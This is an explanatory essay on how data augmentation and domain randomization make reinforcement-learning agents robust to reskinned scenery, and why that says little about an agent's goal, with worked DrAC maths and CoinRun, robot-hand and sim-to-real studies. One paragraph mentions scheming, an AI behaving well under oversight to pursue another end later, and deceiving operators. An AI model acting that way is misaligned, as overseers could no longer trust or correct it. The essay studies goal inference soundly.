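# Robustness from data augmentation and domain randomization: what it shows about an agent's goal

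## What a reskinning test is meant to show

In a reskinning test, an experimenter changes how a task looks or reads without changing the task itself, then checks whether a trained AI agent behaves as it did before. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learns to run from the left end of a level to the right end, past obstacles and enemies, and to pick up a coin. The experimenter then repaints the background, and the agent still collects the coin.

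An agent that behaves the same after its scenery is repainted may do so simply because it trained on repainted scenery. If it has earned its reward in front of dozens of backdrops, it will probably cope with one more, whether or not it has anything worth calling a goal. Some people would instead infer that the agent wants the coin, or, more boldly, that it wants to succeed at whatever task it faces. This inference has some appeal, because the behaviour stayed the same when the pictures changed, so whatever drives it cannot depend much on the pictures, and a goal would fit that description.

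Training of this sort is ordinary practice. CoinRun picks each level's background at random from 34 options and its ground from 6, according to *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019). Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built the same random variation of backgrounds and objects into all 16 games of Procgen, the benchmark suite that now includes CoinRun. Designers hope that, with a large enough training set, the test case "may appear as just another variation" of what the agent has already met (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). This is good engineering, but it also makes a passed reskinning test hard to interpret.

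### The parts of a task

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. In CoinRun, it includes the positions of the character, the enemies, the platforms and the coin. The agent usually gets only an *observation*, which in CoinRun is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. The *observation map* is the function that turns the state into the observation. In an example from *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), the state consists of the positions and velocities of a robot's actuators (the motors that move it), and the observation is a stack of camera images taken from one angle, so moving the camera changes the observation without changing the state.

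The agent picks an *action*, such as a jump or a step to the right, based on an observation. The *dynamics* determine how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns. In CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), taking the coin gives a fixed positive reward and nothing else gives any. A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The *policy* is the agent's learned behaviour written as a function π, where π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a on seeing observation o. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

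The reward is part of the training set-up, not a goal inside the agent. The algorithm uses it to shape the policy, which need not contain any representation of it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) concludes that training on a reward does not guarantee that the resulting model pursues that reward, since it may have learned to pursue a stand-in that earned just as much reward in training. An experimenter therefore cannot read the agent's goal off the reward function, and has to change something and watch how the agent behaves.

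A test can change several things about an agent's environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a self-driving car. Weather and daylight alter its observation map, a different road surface alters the dynamics, a different city alters the car's starting states, and a different destination alters the reward.

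A *cosmetic change* alters only the observation map. The formal version is called a block MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task whose next state depends only on the present state and action. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) considers a family of environments that share states, actions and dynamics, but each have their own function for producing observations from states. Every observation must still determine the state that produced it, a condition testers can easily overlook. In Heist, another Procgen game, a repaint can break this condition. Its locks come in three colours, and a key opens only the lock of its own colour. A filter that merged two of those colours would look harmless but would withhold information the agent needs, so the tester could infer nothing about the agent's goals if it then failed.

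### Three accounts of one behaviour

Suppose the agent jumps a pit, runs on and takes the coin. At least three different things could explain this behavior.

The agent could have a *unified success drive*, meaning a single disposition, active across tasks, to find out what counts as success and bring it about. Such an agent has worked out that getting the coin counts as success in this game, and it jumps the pit because the pit is in the way. In a different game, the same disposition would lead it to pursue a different object.

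The agent could instead be using *context-triggered heuristics*, learned habits that are triggered by particular features of a situation and represent no general goal. One habit might be to jump when a strip of green turf breaks off ahead, and another to press right when no other habit is triggered. Together they would bring the character to the coin, even though neither depends on the coin.

Or the agent could have *broadened heuristics*, which are habits of the same sort but with wider triggers, because training showed the agent many variants of one situation. It now jumps whenever the ground breaks off ahead, whether the ground is turf, sand or stone. It still has no goal, but this is much harder to detect.

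On a familiar level, the three agents behave alike. On a repainted level, the agent with the turf habit may fall into the pit, unless the new paint leaves its trigger intact. The agent with broadened heuristics and the agent with the drive both pass. These two are especially hard to tell apart in CoinRun because the coin is always at the far right, so "run right and jump what is in the way" earns as much as "get the coin". When researchers later moved the coin, the two strategies no longer matched.

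Reliable coin collecting is even weaker evidence that an agent wants to succeed in general. Even an agent that really does seek coins has only a goal about coins. To show a disposition that is active across tasks, a tester needs more than one task, and reskinning a game doesn't create a new task.

There is also an intermediate case between habit and a general drive, which a test by Langosco and colleagues brings out. The test distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit by comparing how probable a path through an environment is under a mixture of *agents*, each of which seeks some goal, and under a mixture of *devices*, each of which maps inputs to actions by a fixed rule. They tried it on a 20-by-20 grid with paths they had constructed themselves, so the right answers were known. A path that goes to the goal wherever it lies was given a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's. A path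 that wanders at random until it happens on one memorised route, then follows it, scored 0.0674. The intermediate case, a path that goes straight to the square where the goal used to be, regardless of where the goal is now, also scored 0.9999.

That last policy is competent and flexible, and it reaches its square from any starting point. By this measure it has a goal, but the goal is wrong and very local, far short of a unified drive to succeed. Showing that an agent behaves as if it had a goal therefore doesn't show that it has a general one. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. For agents of practical size, testers have to rely on behavioural experiments such as reskinning.

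The difference matters because the two accounts predict different behaviour in situations the agent was not trained on. An agent with a bundle of habits would do whatever the new situation happens to trigger, which will often be incompetent and may amount to very little. A unified success drive would carry over, along with the agent's competence. Accounts of *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well under oversight so that it can pursue some other end later, often assume a drive of this kind, because the system has to connect its conduct in one situation with a benefit in another. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue, briefly, that a system competently pursuing a misaligned goal may deceive its operators to achieve it, though their experiments do not test for deception. Whether training on many contexts tends to select for such drives is a separate dispute, which involves the behavioral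 selection model, an account of how training favours some motivations over others.

### Same action, same outcome

Researchers use the word *invariance* for two kinds of steadiness that have little to do with each other.

When only textures or lighting change, the right action stays the same. If the character stands one step from a pit, it should jump, in front of a forest or a cave. Write O₁ and O₂ for the observation maps before and after the repaint. Same-action invariance then means that

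π(a | O₁(s)) = π(a | O₂(s)) for every state s and every action a.

It is reasonable to demand that an agent behave the same way after a cosmetic change. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows theoretically that one policy can be optimal across environments that differ only in how they render their states, given a suitable shared encoding of those states.

When the layout changes, the right action changes too. If the pit moves three steps to the left, an agent that jumps at the same moment as before dies. The outcome should stay the same, with the agent getting the coin, but the agent can only achieve this by acting differently. Perfect same-action invariance across layouts would therefore make an agent play very badly.

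Same-action invariance is easy to produce, because a designer can train it directly by penalising any difference between the agent's responses to an image and to a recoloured copy. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent could reduce one such penalty to zero by giving the same response to every input. In practice the pressure to earn reward rules that out, but invariance to recolouring does not by itself show that an agent is using the screen, since an agent that ignored the screen would also be invariant.

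Experiments also show that the two invariances are separable, since training can make an agent better at handling new backgrounds and worse at handling new levels. Ko and Ok trained agents on Procgen games with 200 levels and a single background, then tested them separately on new backgrounds and on new levels. They set the score of an agent trained without image transformations at 1. Training with random convolution, which scrambles colours and textures, raised scores on new backgrounds to between 1.08 and 2.11, depending on the training method, and lowered scores on new levels to between 0.70 and 0.87. Random cropping, which blanks out everything outside a randomly chosen rectangle, did the reverse under four of five methods, raising scores on new levels to between 1.09 and 1.80 and lowering scores on new backgrounds to between 0.87 and 0.95. The fifth method, which simply fed cropped images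 to the learner, lowered scores on both tests and in training. The random convolution averages cover seven games and the cropping averages six, with only partial overlap, so the effect sizes are not comparable between the two treatments, though the pattern within each is clear enough.

A single score on a generalisation benchmark usually doesn't identify which kind of steadiness the agent showed, because the benchmark often varies several things at once. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 34 mix several kinds of variation, including Procgen, and only 10 vary the observation map alone.

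Same-outcome invariance is the more interesting of the two when looking for a goal, because something in the agent has to adjust its actions to reach the same outcome. In CoinRun, it is still not enough evidence of a goal. New layouts move the pits and saws but leave the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that is good at getting past obstacles and tends to move right will collect the coin in nearly all of them.

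### A second cause that travels with the first

A gardener spreads fertiliser on the tomato plants along a south-facing wall and gives none to the plants in the shade. By August the fertilised plants are taller. The fertiliser may have caused this, but those plants also had more sun, which alone would have made them taller. The sun is a *confound*, a second difference that accompanies the one under study and could produce the same result without it. To separate the two effects, the gardener has to fertilise some of the shaded plants and leave some of the sunny ones unfertilised. Measuring the original plants more carefully would not separate them.

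An agent may pass a reskinning test because its training images were varied, rather than because of the goal it supposedly has. Lee and colleagues showed how large the effect of varied images can be. They trained agents on one CoinRun level, then changed only the style of the background. An agent with ordinary training collected the coin 100% of the time on the familiar background and 34.6% of the time on new ones. A second agent trained on the same level for the same reward, but most of its images first passed through a randomly drawn filter that distorted colours and textures. An added penalty also pushed the agent to represent the distorted and clean versions of an image similarly. This agent scored 100% on the familiar background and 78.1% on new ones. These are averages over three training runs, with a spread of about four points either way.

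The two agents had the same reward and layout, but a difference in how their images were treated more than doubled the pass rate. Someone who saw only the second agent, and knew nothing of its training, might well have thought it was more strongly attached to the coin.

One could reply that the distorted pictures may have changed what the agent pursues by making every cue except the coin unreliable, in which case the higher score would reflect a better goal. The experiment cannot exclude this, but it doesn't particularly support it either. With only one level in training, the agent could get full marks by learning a single route past fixed obstacles, and a broadened heuristic would also produce a route that still works after repainting.

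The ordinary agent's failures are ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues used an entropy score to measure how widely spread the image regions behind each decision were, with higher scores meaning a wider spread. Between known and new scenery, the score rose from 2.77 to 3.54 for the ordinary agent, but only from 2.28 to 2.44 for the agent trained on distorted pictures. The ordinary agent seems to have been unable to pick out the obstacles and the coin in new scenery, and an agent with a good goal would also fail if it could not see what it was looking for. A tester needs to know which changes of appearance the training run already contained before reading much into either result.

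## Identify the invariances trained in by data augmentation

Anyone judging a reskinning test should begin with the agent's training and list the changes of appearance that it taught the agent to ignore. Many of them come from *data augmentation*, in which a developer transforms the agent's observations during training, for example by cropping or recolouring the images. The transformation works on the finished picture. If O(s) is the image that a game draws of state s, and f is a recolouring, then the agent trains on f(O(s)) as well as, or instead of, O(s), while the dynamics and the reward stay as they were. The developer is in effect training the agent under extra observation maps, and a tester who repaints a level makes the same sort of change. (Domain randomization varies the simulator's settings before it draws the picture, and needs a list of its own.)

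In *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) sort the classic transformations into geometric changes such as cropping and rotating, changes of colour and light, added noise, blends with unrelated pictures, and erased patches. They also give two reasons for using these transformations. One is to get more training out of the same experience, in which case the developer picks mild transformations that leave the best action and the expected reward unchanged. The other is to prepare the agent for known differences in the test scenery, for instance by varying the colours in training because the backgrounds will have new colours later.

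### Two routes to a steady response

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes two ways of training this steadiness. One, *implicit regularisation*, puts transformed images through the ordinary training loss, the quantity that training reduces. If an agent jumped a pit and then collected the coin, training makes the jump more likely on the original image. If the developer recolours the image but keeps the record of the action and its result, training makes the jump more likely on the recoloured image too. The loss doesn't compare the two responses, but they become similar because the agent learned both from the same events. RAD (Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data) works this way.

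*Explicit regularisation* adds a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the agent's outputs for the original and the transformed image. The loss therefore penalises any reaction to the recolouring, even one that would not have reduced the agent's reward.

### DrAC, term by term

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, took the explicit route with DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic). They built it on PPO, or proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two things side by side. The actor is the policy π. The critic is a value function V, which estimates how much reward the agent will still collect, given what it now sees. After each batch of play, PPO computes an *advantage* A for every action in the batch, meaning how much better the action turned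 out than the critic's estimate. It then adjusts the policy to raise the average of

[π(a | o) / π_old(a | o)] × A

where π_old is the policy that gathered the batch. PPO updates the policy several times from one batch, and the fraction corrects for how far the policy has moved in the meantime. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the fraction is exactly 1.

Naive augmentation breaks this correction. Suppose the agent has two actions, and on the original image it jumps with probability 0.8 and presses right with probability 0.2. On a recoloured copy, it gives each action probability 0.5. If the developer computes the top of the fraction from the recoloured image and the bottom from the original, the result is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for jumping and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for pressing right, although the policy has not changed yet. The algorithm treats a difference between two images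 as a change in the policy over time.

This distorts what the agent learns. PPO stops encouraging a successful action once its fraction passes a cap, which was 1.2 in these experiments. If pressing right had worked, its fraction would already be over the cap, so the update would not encourage it on the recoloured image. Raileanu and colleagues point out that some transformations can make the fraction arbitrarily large. Using the recoloured image in the bottom of the fraction as well would restore the 1, but it would still be wrong, because the agent chose its action based on the original image.

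The problem also occurs in practice. Raileanu and colleagues used the naive method to train agents on greyscale and randomly filtered images in three Procgen games (Chaser, Miner and StarPilot). These agents did much worse than plain PPO agents, which were trained without augmentation. With the same transformations, DrAC did about as well as plain PPO or better.

DrAC leaves the PPO objective to the original images. The transformed images enter only through two added terms:

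G_π = Σ_a π(a | o) ln [π(a | o) / π(a | f(o))]

G_V = [V(o) − V(f(o))]²

The first is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. The second is the squared difference between the critic's two estimates. DrAC maximises

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V)

where J_PPO is the ordinary PPO objective and α sets the weight of the penalty. Raileanu and colleagues tried six values of α and settled on 0.1.

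For the observation above, G_π = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. If the critic's estimate is 6 for the original image and 5.5 for the recoloured one, G_V = 0.25. Together they lower the objective by 0.1 × 0.443, or about 0.044. Training can recover that loss by making the responses to the two images more similar. Once the agent jumps with probability 0.78 on the recoloured image, G_π falls to about 0.001. To keep training stable, the penalty adjusts the network only through its outputs for the transformed image, so the response to the recoloured image moves towards the response to the original.

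Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on the full range of levels. On a scale where plain PPO scores 100, DrAC averaged 138 in testing and RAD averaged 131, with each method using its best transformation for each game. The scores had a spread of about 10 points, so DrAC's 7-point advantage over RAD is modest.

A second experiment, closer to a reskinning test, replaced the background of a training image with one from another Procgen game and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The average divergence was 0.25 for plain PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that picks its own transformations. Both augmented agents were less affected than plain PPO, but even the penalised DrAC agent, which was affected least, still reacted to the new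 background.

### A random filter in front of the agent

Network randomization, the method Lee and colleagues used to raise success on new CoinRun backgrounds, combines both routes. They put a single convolutional layer between the screen and the agent. The layer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of a 3 by 3 neighbourhood of input pixels. They drew new random weights for it at every training iteration, which changed colours and textures but left the pits where they were. They left the image unaltered with probability 0.1, because training only on distorted images can make learning harder. The agent also acted on the distorted images while gathering experience, so the mismatch between images that causes problems for naive augmentation does not seem to arise.

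The explicit part, *feature matching*, penalises the squared distance ‖h(f(o)) − h(o)‖², where h stands for the activations in the layer just before the policy's output. It compares the internal features that lead up to the agent's action, whereas DrAC compares what the agent does with the two images. The penalty's weight in the loss was only 0.002.

In the one-level CoinRun experiment, agents trained with the random filter alone succeeded 76.7% of the time on the 26 new backgrounds, against 78.1% for the full method. The penalty's extra 1.4 points are within the spread between runs, so nearly all the gain came from the implicit route. Agents trained with other augmentations succeeded far less often. Varying brightness, contrast and saturation gave 43.1%, covering parts of the image with coloured boxes gave 41.9%, and greyscale gave 26.9%, below the ordinary agent's 34.6%. "Trained with data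 augmentation" is therefore too vague a description to be much use to a tester.

In a second, larger experiment, Lee and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and tested them on 1,000 other levels with the remaining themes. Agents trained with their method had a success rate of 58.7%, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with coloured boxes. Because the layouts changed along with the scenery, this result mixes same-action and same-outcome invariance.

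During testing, Lee and colleagues also passed each image through ten random filters and averaged the resulting action probabilities. Some of the agent's robustness therefore comes from this averaging, and a tester who left it out would be testing a slightly different system.

They also examined the agent's internal features, using a measure called *cycle-consistency*. Human players recorded runs of the level in front of several backgrounds. The researchers matched a frame from one run to the frame in a second run whose features, as the agent computes them, were closest. They then matched that second frame back to its closest frame in the first run. The original frame counted as consistent if this final match was within one time step of it. The share of consistent frames rose from 18.9% for the ordinary agent to 67.8% with network randomization. On a stricter version that also goes through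 a third run, it rose from 4.4% to 43.3%.

The second agent evidently matches the same moments of play across different scenery. But either a feature meaning "the coin is near" or one meaning "this is the second pit" could produce that match, particularly when there is only one level.

### How much the route matters

Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024) compared the two routes in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For the critic, an explicit penalty that trains the original and the transformed image towards the same target is equivalent to implicit training with extra weight on the original image.

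The difference between implicit and explicit methods is larger for the policy. In the implicit methods analysed, the critic's scores for an image set the policy's target for that image, so the policy learns towards a different target for each version of an image until the critic scores all versions alike. An explicit KL term trains the policy to respond similarly to all versions from the start.

Hu and colleagues trained agents to make a simulated two-legged body run, using randomly shifted images, and measured how differently each agent responded to two shifted copies of an image. The KL divergence between the responses was 0.266 under RAD and 0.293 under DrQ, an implicit method that averages the critic's training targets over several shifted copies. Adding a KL penalty to DrQ cut the divergence to 0.099, about a third of its previous value. All three agents had trained on random shifts,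 so a tester who knew only the name of the transformation would miss this difference. They also found that an agent needs more updates to become invariant to random convolution, which has endless variants, than to small shifts, so the amount of training matters too.

Both routes are still in use. *Now You See That* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that walk using raw camera images, describes augmentation as a fundamental technique and cites DrAC's penalty as one way of getting features that ignore noise. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) combines several transformations to increase variety. Some agents also learn a model of how their environment changes. *VIGOR* (2026) argues that these agents need both steady image processing and a learned model whose predictions stay consistent when the scenery changes.

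A judge can easily overlook some newer sources of invariance. Contrastive methods such as CURL train an agent to compute similar features for two transformed copies of one image, and different features for other images, so the augmentation is part of an auxiliary task. Other developers use a frozen image encoder that someone else trained. The agent may then ignore many changes in appearance even if its own training included no augmented images.

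Developers can also generate new scenery. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) replaced half of a real robot dataset with generated views. Robots then succeeded more often across three physical manipulation tasks, both with unfamiliar distracting objects and with altered workspaces. In a case like this, the list of changes the robot was trained on has to include the generated scenes.

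### What the losses leave open

None of the added terms refers to a goal. DrAC's penalty is computed from action probabilities and value estimates, and the feature-matching term is computed from activations. These terms limit how much those quantities vary with appearance, and they would be equally small for an agent that seeks the coin and for one that runs right and jumps at gaps. Only the ordinary objective depends on the reward, and the reward does not determine what the agent aims at.

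In the worked example, G_π is 0.193 whether the agent jumps to reach the coin or because the turf ends. Reducing G_π trains the agent to respond to the recoloured image as it does to the original, whatever the reason for that response. If the agent started with a habit tied to green turf, this training probably extends the habit to turf of other colours.

Mirroring CoinRun images from left to right is a badly chosen transformation because it puts the coin on the left. An agent that presses right on the original image can bring G_π to zero by also pressing right on the mirrored one, away from the coin. Raileanu and colleagues define a suitable transformation as one that preserves the policy and the value function, but the developer has to judge whether it does, and the formula works the same way if that judgment is wrong.

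An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how easily a tester could mistake an agent's target. They changed CoinRun so that the agent had to collect a good coin and avoid a bad one of a different colour. A filter that keeps changing colours should make this difficult, but the agent still did well, even on new backgrounds. Lee and colleagues explain that it could use other cues, such as location, because the layout was fixed. If so, an agent that seemed to prefer gold coins to silver ones had learned where to go instead.

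Augmentation can still change what a network relies on if the transformation scrambles the unwanted cue. Lee and colleagues also trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary classifier got 40.3% right, which suggests it had largely learned to sort by brightness. With the random filter and feature matching, it got 84.4%. Heavy recolouring in training is therefore evidence against the rival explanation that an agent follows a colour. In ordinary CoinRun, the rival explanation is that the agent simply heads right. Recolouring is not evidence against that, because it leaves left and right unchanged.

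### The record to ask for

A judge should ask the developer for four facts about each transformation: exactly what it did, over what range, how often the agent encountered it, and whether the loss explicitly penalised the agent for reacting to it. A record of these facts for the two methods above, as their designers applied them to CoinRun, would look roughly like this.

| | DrAC (Raileanu and colleagues) | Network randomization (Lee and colleagues) |
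|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Random convolution, the best of eight candidates for this game | Random convolution, one layer with a 3-by-3 filter |
| Range | Random filter weights | Weights from a normal distribution scaled to the size of the layer |
| Frequency | Every update, always alongside the original image | New weights every iteration, with unaltered images 10% of the time |
| Explicit penalty | On action probabilities and value estimates, weight 0.1 | On internal features, weight 0.002 |

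Identifying an invariance requires knowing exactly what the transformation does, because developers use the same name for different transformations. In Ko and Ok's experiments, random cropping blanked out everything outside a rectangle. Raileanu and colleagues' version adds a 12-pixel border and cuts out a window of the original size, which shifts the picture by up to 12 pixels in any direction. An agent trained with one version may have had no practice with the other.

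A tester needs to know the range of each augmentation to tell whether a test image goes beyond the training. When Lee and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and saturation, they drew each setting from between 0.5 and 1.5, so a test at 2 would go beyond the training but a test at 1.2 would not. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) notes that robot simulators which vary the camera position often use a few preset positions or move it only slightly. A training record that lists only "randomised camera" could therefore refer to very little variation.

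The frequency of each transformation should come from the training logs where possible, because a settings file may list transformations that the agent rarely saw. For example, one version of DrAC chooses among eight transformations during training, favouring those that have recently led to higher scores. In the game Ninja it settled on colour changes only after 15 million of 25 million training steps, while in Dodgeball it settled on cropping much earlier. The two agents therefore trained on very different mixes of transformations, even though both runs had the same list.

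The entry on penalties should cover side tasks as well as the main loss. The record should name any pretrained encoder, describe any generated scenes, and state whether the developer averages over transformed images when running the agent. If the developer cannot supply a record, the judge should at least assume that the agent trained on cropped images, since Ma and colleagues report that almost all image-based reinforcement learning algorithms use cropping or similar augmentations as routine preprocessing.

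## Identify what domain randomization varied and how the policy copes

A developer can also add variety through *domain randomization*, which means sampling new simulator settings during training. A table may be striped in one episode and plain in the next, or a floor may be slippery and then rough. (An episode is one run of the task, such as one level of CoinRun.) Domain randomization can change things that image filters can't, including the physics. A judge needs a list of these settings too, and needs to know whether the policy ignores each setting or works out its current value and adjusts.

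### From simulator to robot

Roboticists train policies in simulation because trial-and-error learning takes many trials, which are slow and sometimes dangerous on real hardware. But simulators are inaccurate. They leave out effects such as wear and slack in the gears, and their images lack the richness and noise of real camera images. A policy that works in the simulator may therefore fail on the robot. Roboticists call this the *sim-to-real* problem, and they call the mismatch that causes it the *reality gap*.

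In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) made the simulator more varied instead of more accurate. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, and did not try to make the training scenes look like a real room. For each image, they randomly picked flat colours, gradients or checker patterns as new textures for the table, the floor, the robot and the objects. They also varied the lights, the camera, the positions of the objects, and the number and shape of *distractors*, which are other objects the network has to ignore.

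They then tested the network on 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric objects, without training it on any real images of the task. It located the objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Accuracy fell sharply when they trained it with fewer than 1,000 textures. Random textures alone did not prepare the network for clutter. A network trained without distractors did almost as well as the full version on an object alone (an error of 1.5 cm against 1.3 cm), but with real distractors on the table its error was 7.2 cm against 1.8 cm.

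Tobin and colleagues also used two of these detectors to guide a real robot arm, which picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. The detectors supplied only coordinates, and off-the-shelf planning software chose the movements. The detectors coped with the change from checkerboards to a real room without choosing actions or having a goal, so robustness to changes in appearance can come entirely from perception.

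### Rendering, dynamics and layout

Developers use "domain randomization" for three kinds of variation, and each trains something different.

*Rendering randomization* changes how the simulator draws a state, for example with new textures or lighting. The right action stays the same, so training rewards the agent for ignoring the change, much as data augmentation does. The result is a *trained invariance*, meaning that the agent behaves the same way under a change it encountered, or was penalised for reacting to, during training.

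*Layout randomization* moves objects, which changes the correct response. Tobin and colleagues report that their network could get stuck during training, predicting that every object was at the centre of the table. That prediction is useless, even though it stays the same under any new texture. When object positions are random, it produces large errors, so the network has to use something in the image. But layout randomization only has this effect for the things it moves, and in CoinRun it does not move the coin.

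*Dynamics randomization* changes what happens after an action. If a designer lowered gravity in CoinRun, the character would jump further, and the best moment to jump might change even though the screen looked the same. An agent cannot infer gravity from a single image, so it needs either a jump that works well enough at every gravity or a way to find out the current gravity.

Within rendering, the cues a network can rely on depend on which properties are randomised and by how much. Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, trained networks to estimate an object's position and orientation, and found that both random textures and distractors mattered for unfamiliar scenes. They varied the target's colour by only 10% around its real colour, and their network missed the target when a distractor of the same colour was present. Tobin and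 colleagues gave their targets entirely random textures, and their detectors could find an object close to others of the same colour. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a network could easily learn to rely on a colour that barely changes during training.

### Randomization as an intervention

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang et al., 2020) uses causal inference to explain why training with checkerboard tables should help a robot that will never encounter one. It treats rendering randomization and data augmentation as interventions on the observation map, where an *intervention* means setting a variable deliberately instead of watching it vary by itself.

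Suppose the target in a simulator without randomization always sits on a brown table. An agent could learn to reach for brown. If the developer randomizes the table's colour, brown no longer predicts reward, and the agent has to use something else. An unrealistic colour such as purple breaks this correlation as well as a realistic one does. On this account, the variation need not be realistic, as long as it covers the features that will differ in the real world.

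Rendering quality still matters. Alghonaim and Johns compared eight levels of image quality on known scenes without distractors, and the average position error across the image fell from 4.37 cm at the crudest level to 0.53 cm at the best. Much of the gain came from adding directional lights. Randomizing colours can remove misleading cues, but a policy can only learn to use helpful cues such as shadows if the simulator renders them.

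The interventions must also leave the reward and the dynamics unchanged. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a red goal, where a filter that changes the goal's colour would make the image no longer match the reward. They state the condition formally using *bisimulation*, under which two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again equivalent. An intervention is safe if the changed environment is equivalent to the original. They also mention extreme friction as an acceptable unrealistic setting, but friction alters the dynamics, so this condition does not cover it.

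In the same account, Mozifian and colleagues borrow a theorem on when training can identify the variables that directly cause the reward. The theorem assumes a linear relationship and requires an intervention on *every* variable in the state. Recolouring CoinRun never intervenes on the coin's position, so it cannot rule out an agent that simply heads right.

Their experiment on a real robot arm has a similar limitation. They trained three agents in randomized simulations, with augmentation, and gave two of them an extra objective that encouraged invariance. Those two touched the target in 8 and 7 of 10 trials, and the third in 5 of 10, but ten trials per agent are too few to rank them. The task also had a single goal, so although the arm started from random positions, an agent that had learned to move it to one place might have scored as well as one that looked for the target.

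### Ignoring a setting or working it out

A hypothetical robot pushes a box on a floor that is equally likely to be dry or icy and looks the same either way. Only a hard push works on a dry floor, and only a gentle push works on ice. Each successful push earns a reward of 1, and an episode has 100 pushes.

A policy without memory has to treat every push alike. If it pushes hard with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p* on a dry floor and 1 − *p* on ice, which averages to one half whatever *p* is. Over 100 pushes, it averages 50 fewer successes than a policy that is given the floor type. A policy with memory can use the result of its first push to choose correctly from then on, so it averages only half a success fewer.

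Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the simulator draws one environment from a set at the start of each episode and does not tell the agent which. They measure the cost of not knowing as

Gap(π) = V\* − V^π

where V\* is the expected total reward of the best policy for the real environment, and V^π is what the trained policy π earns there. With memory and a finite set of environments, the gap grows at most roughly with the square root of the episode's length. If an episode becomes 100 times longer, the bound on the total loss grows about tenfold, and the bound on the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Without memory, the worst-case loss can keep growing in proportion to the length, as it does with the box.

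The proof makes generous assumptions: the real environment is one of the simulated ones, the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, and training finds the best possible policy. For a judge, the useful part is the distinction between ignoring a setting and inferring it. Ignoring a setting works when the best action does not depend on it, or when one compromise is good enough. Otherwise the policy does better by inferring the setting from recent experience.

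This inference is about the physics. In Chen and colleagues' main model, every environment has the same reward function, so the agent never has to find out what counts as success. They remark that their results also extend to varying rewards, but the usual practice of randomizing friction or mass doesn't require an agent to cope with varying rewards.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

The best-known study of this kind of adaptation is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, by Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019). They trained a control policy entirely in simulation, then used it to turn a real cube with a five-fingered robot hand. The policy had an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries memory from one step to the next.

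"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" introduced *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which sets the ranges of the random settings during training. It begins with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. To decide whether to allow larger cubes, for example, the algorithm fixes the cube's size at its current upper limit, samples the other settings from their own ranges, and records how many goals the policy reaches. Once it has enough results, it raises the limit by a fixed step if their average is above a high threshold, and lowers it if the average is below a low threshold. It adjusts the lower limit, and the limits of every other setting, in the same way. By the end of training, cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm across, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

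Akkaya and colleagues summarise how wide the ranges are with an entropy score:

H = (1/d) Σ ln(φᵢ^high − φᵢ^low)

Here d is the number of settings, and the two φ terms are the upper and lower limits of setting i. Doubling every range adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score.

The first comparison of ADR with hand-chosen ranges used a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The two policies had the same network and learning settings and trained for the same time, just under 14 days. The entropy scores imply that the ADR ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-chosen ones. In simulation, the policy trained on hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the ADR policy 40.5. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 over ten trials each, so choosing by simulated scores alone would have selected the policy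 that did worse on the real hand.

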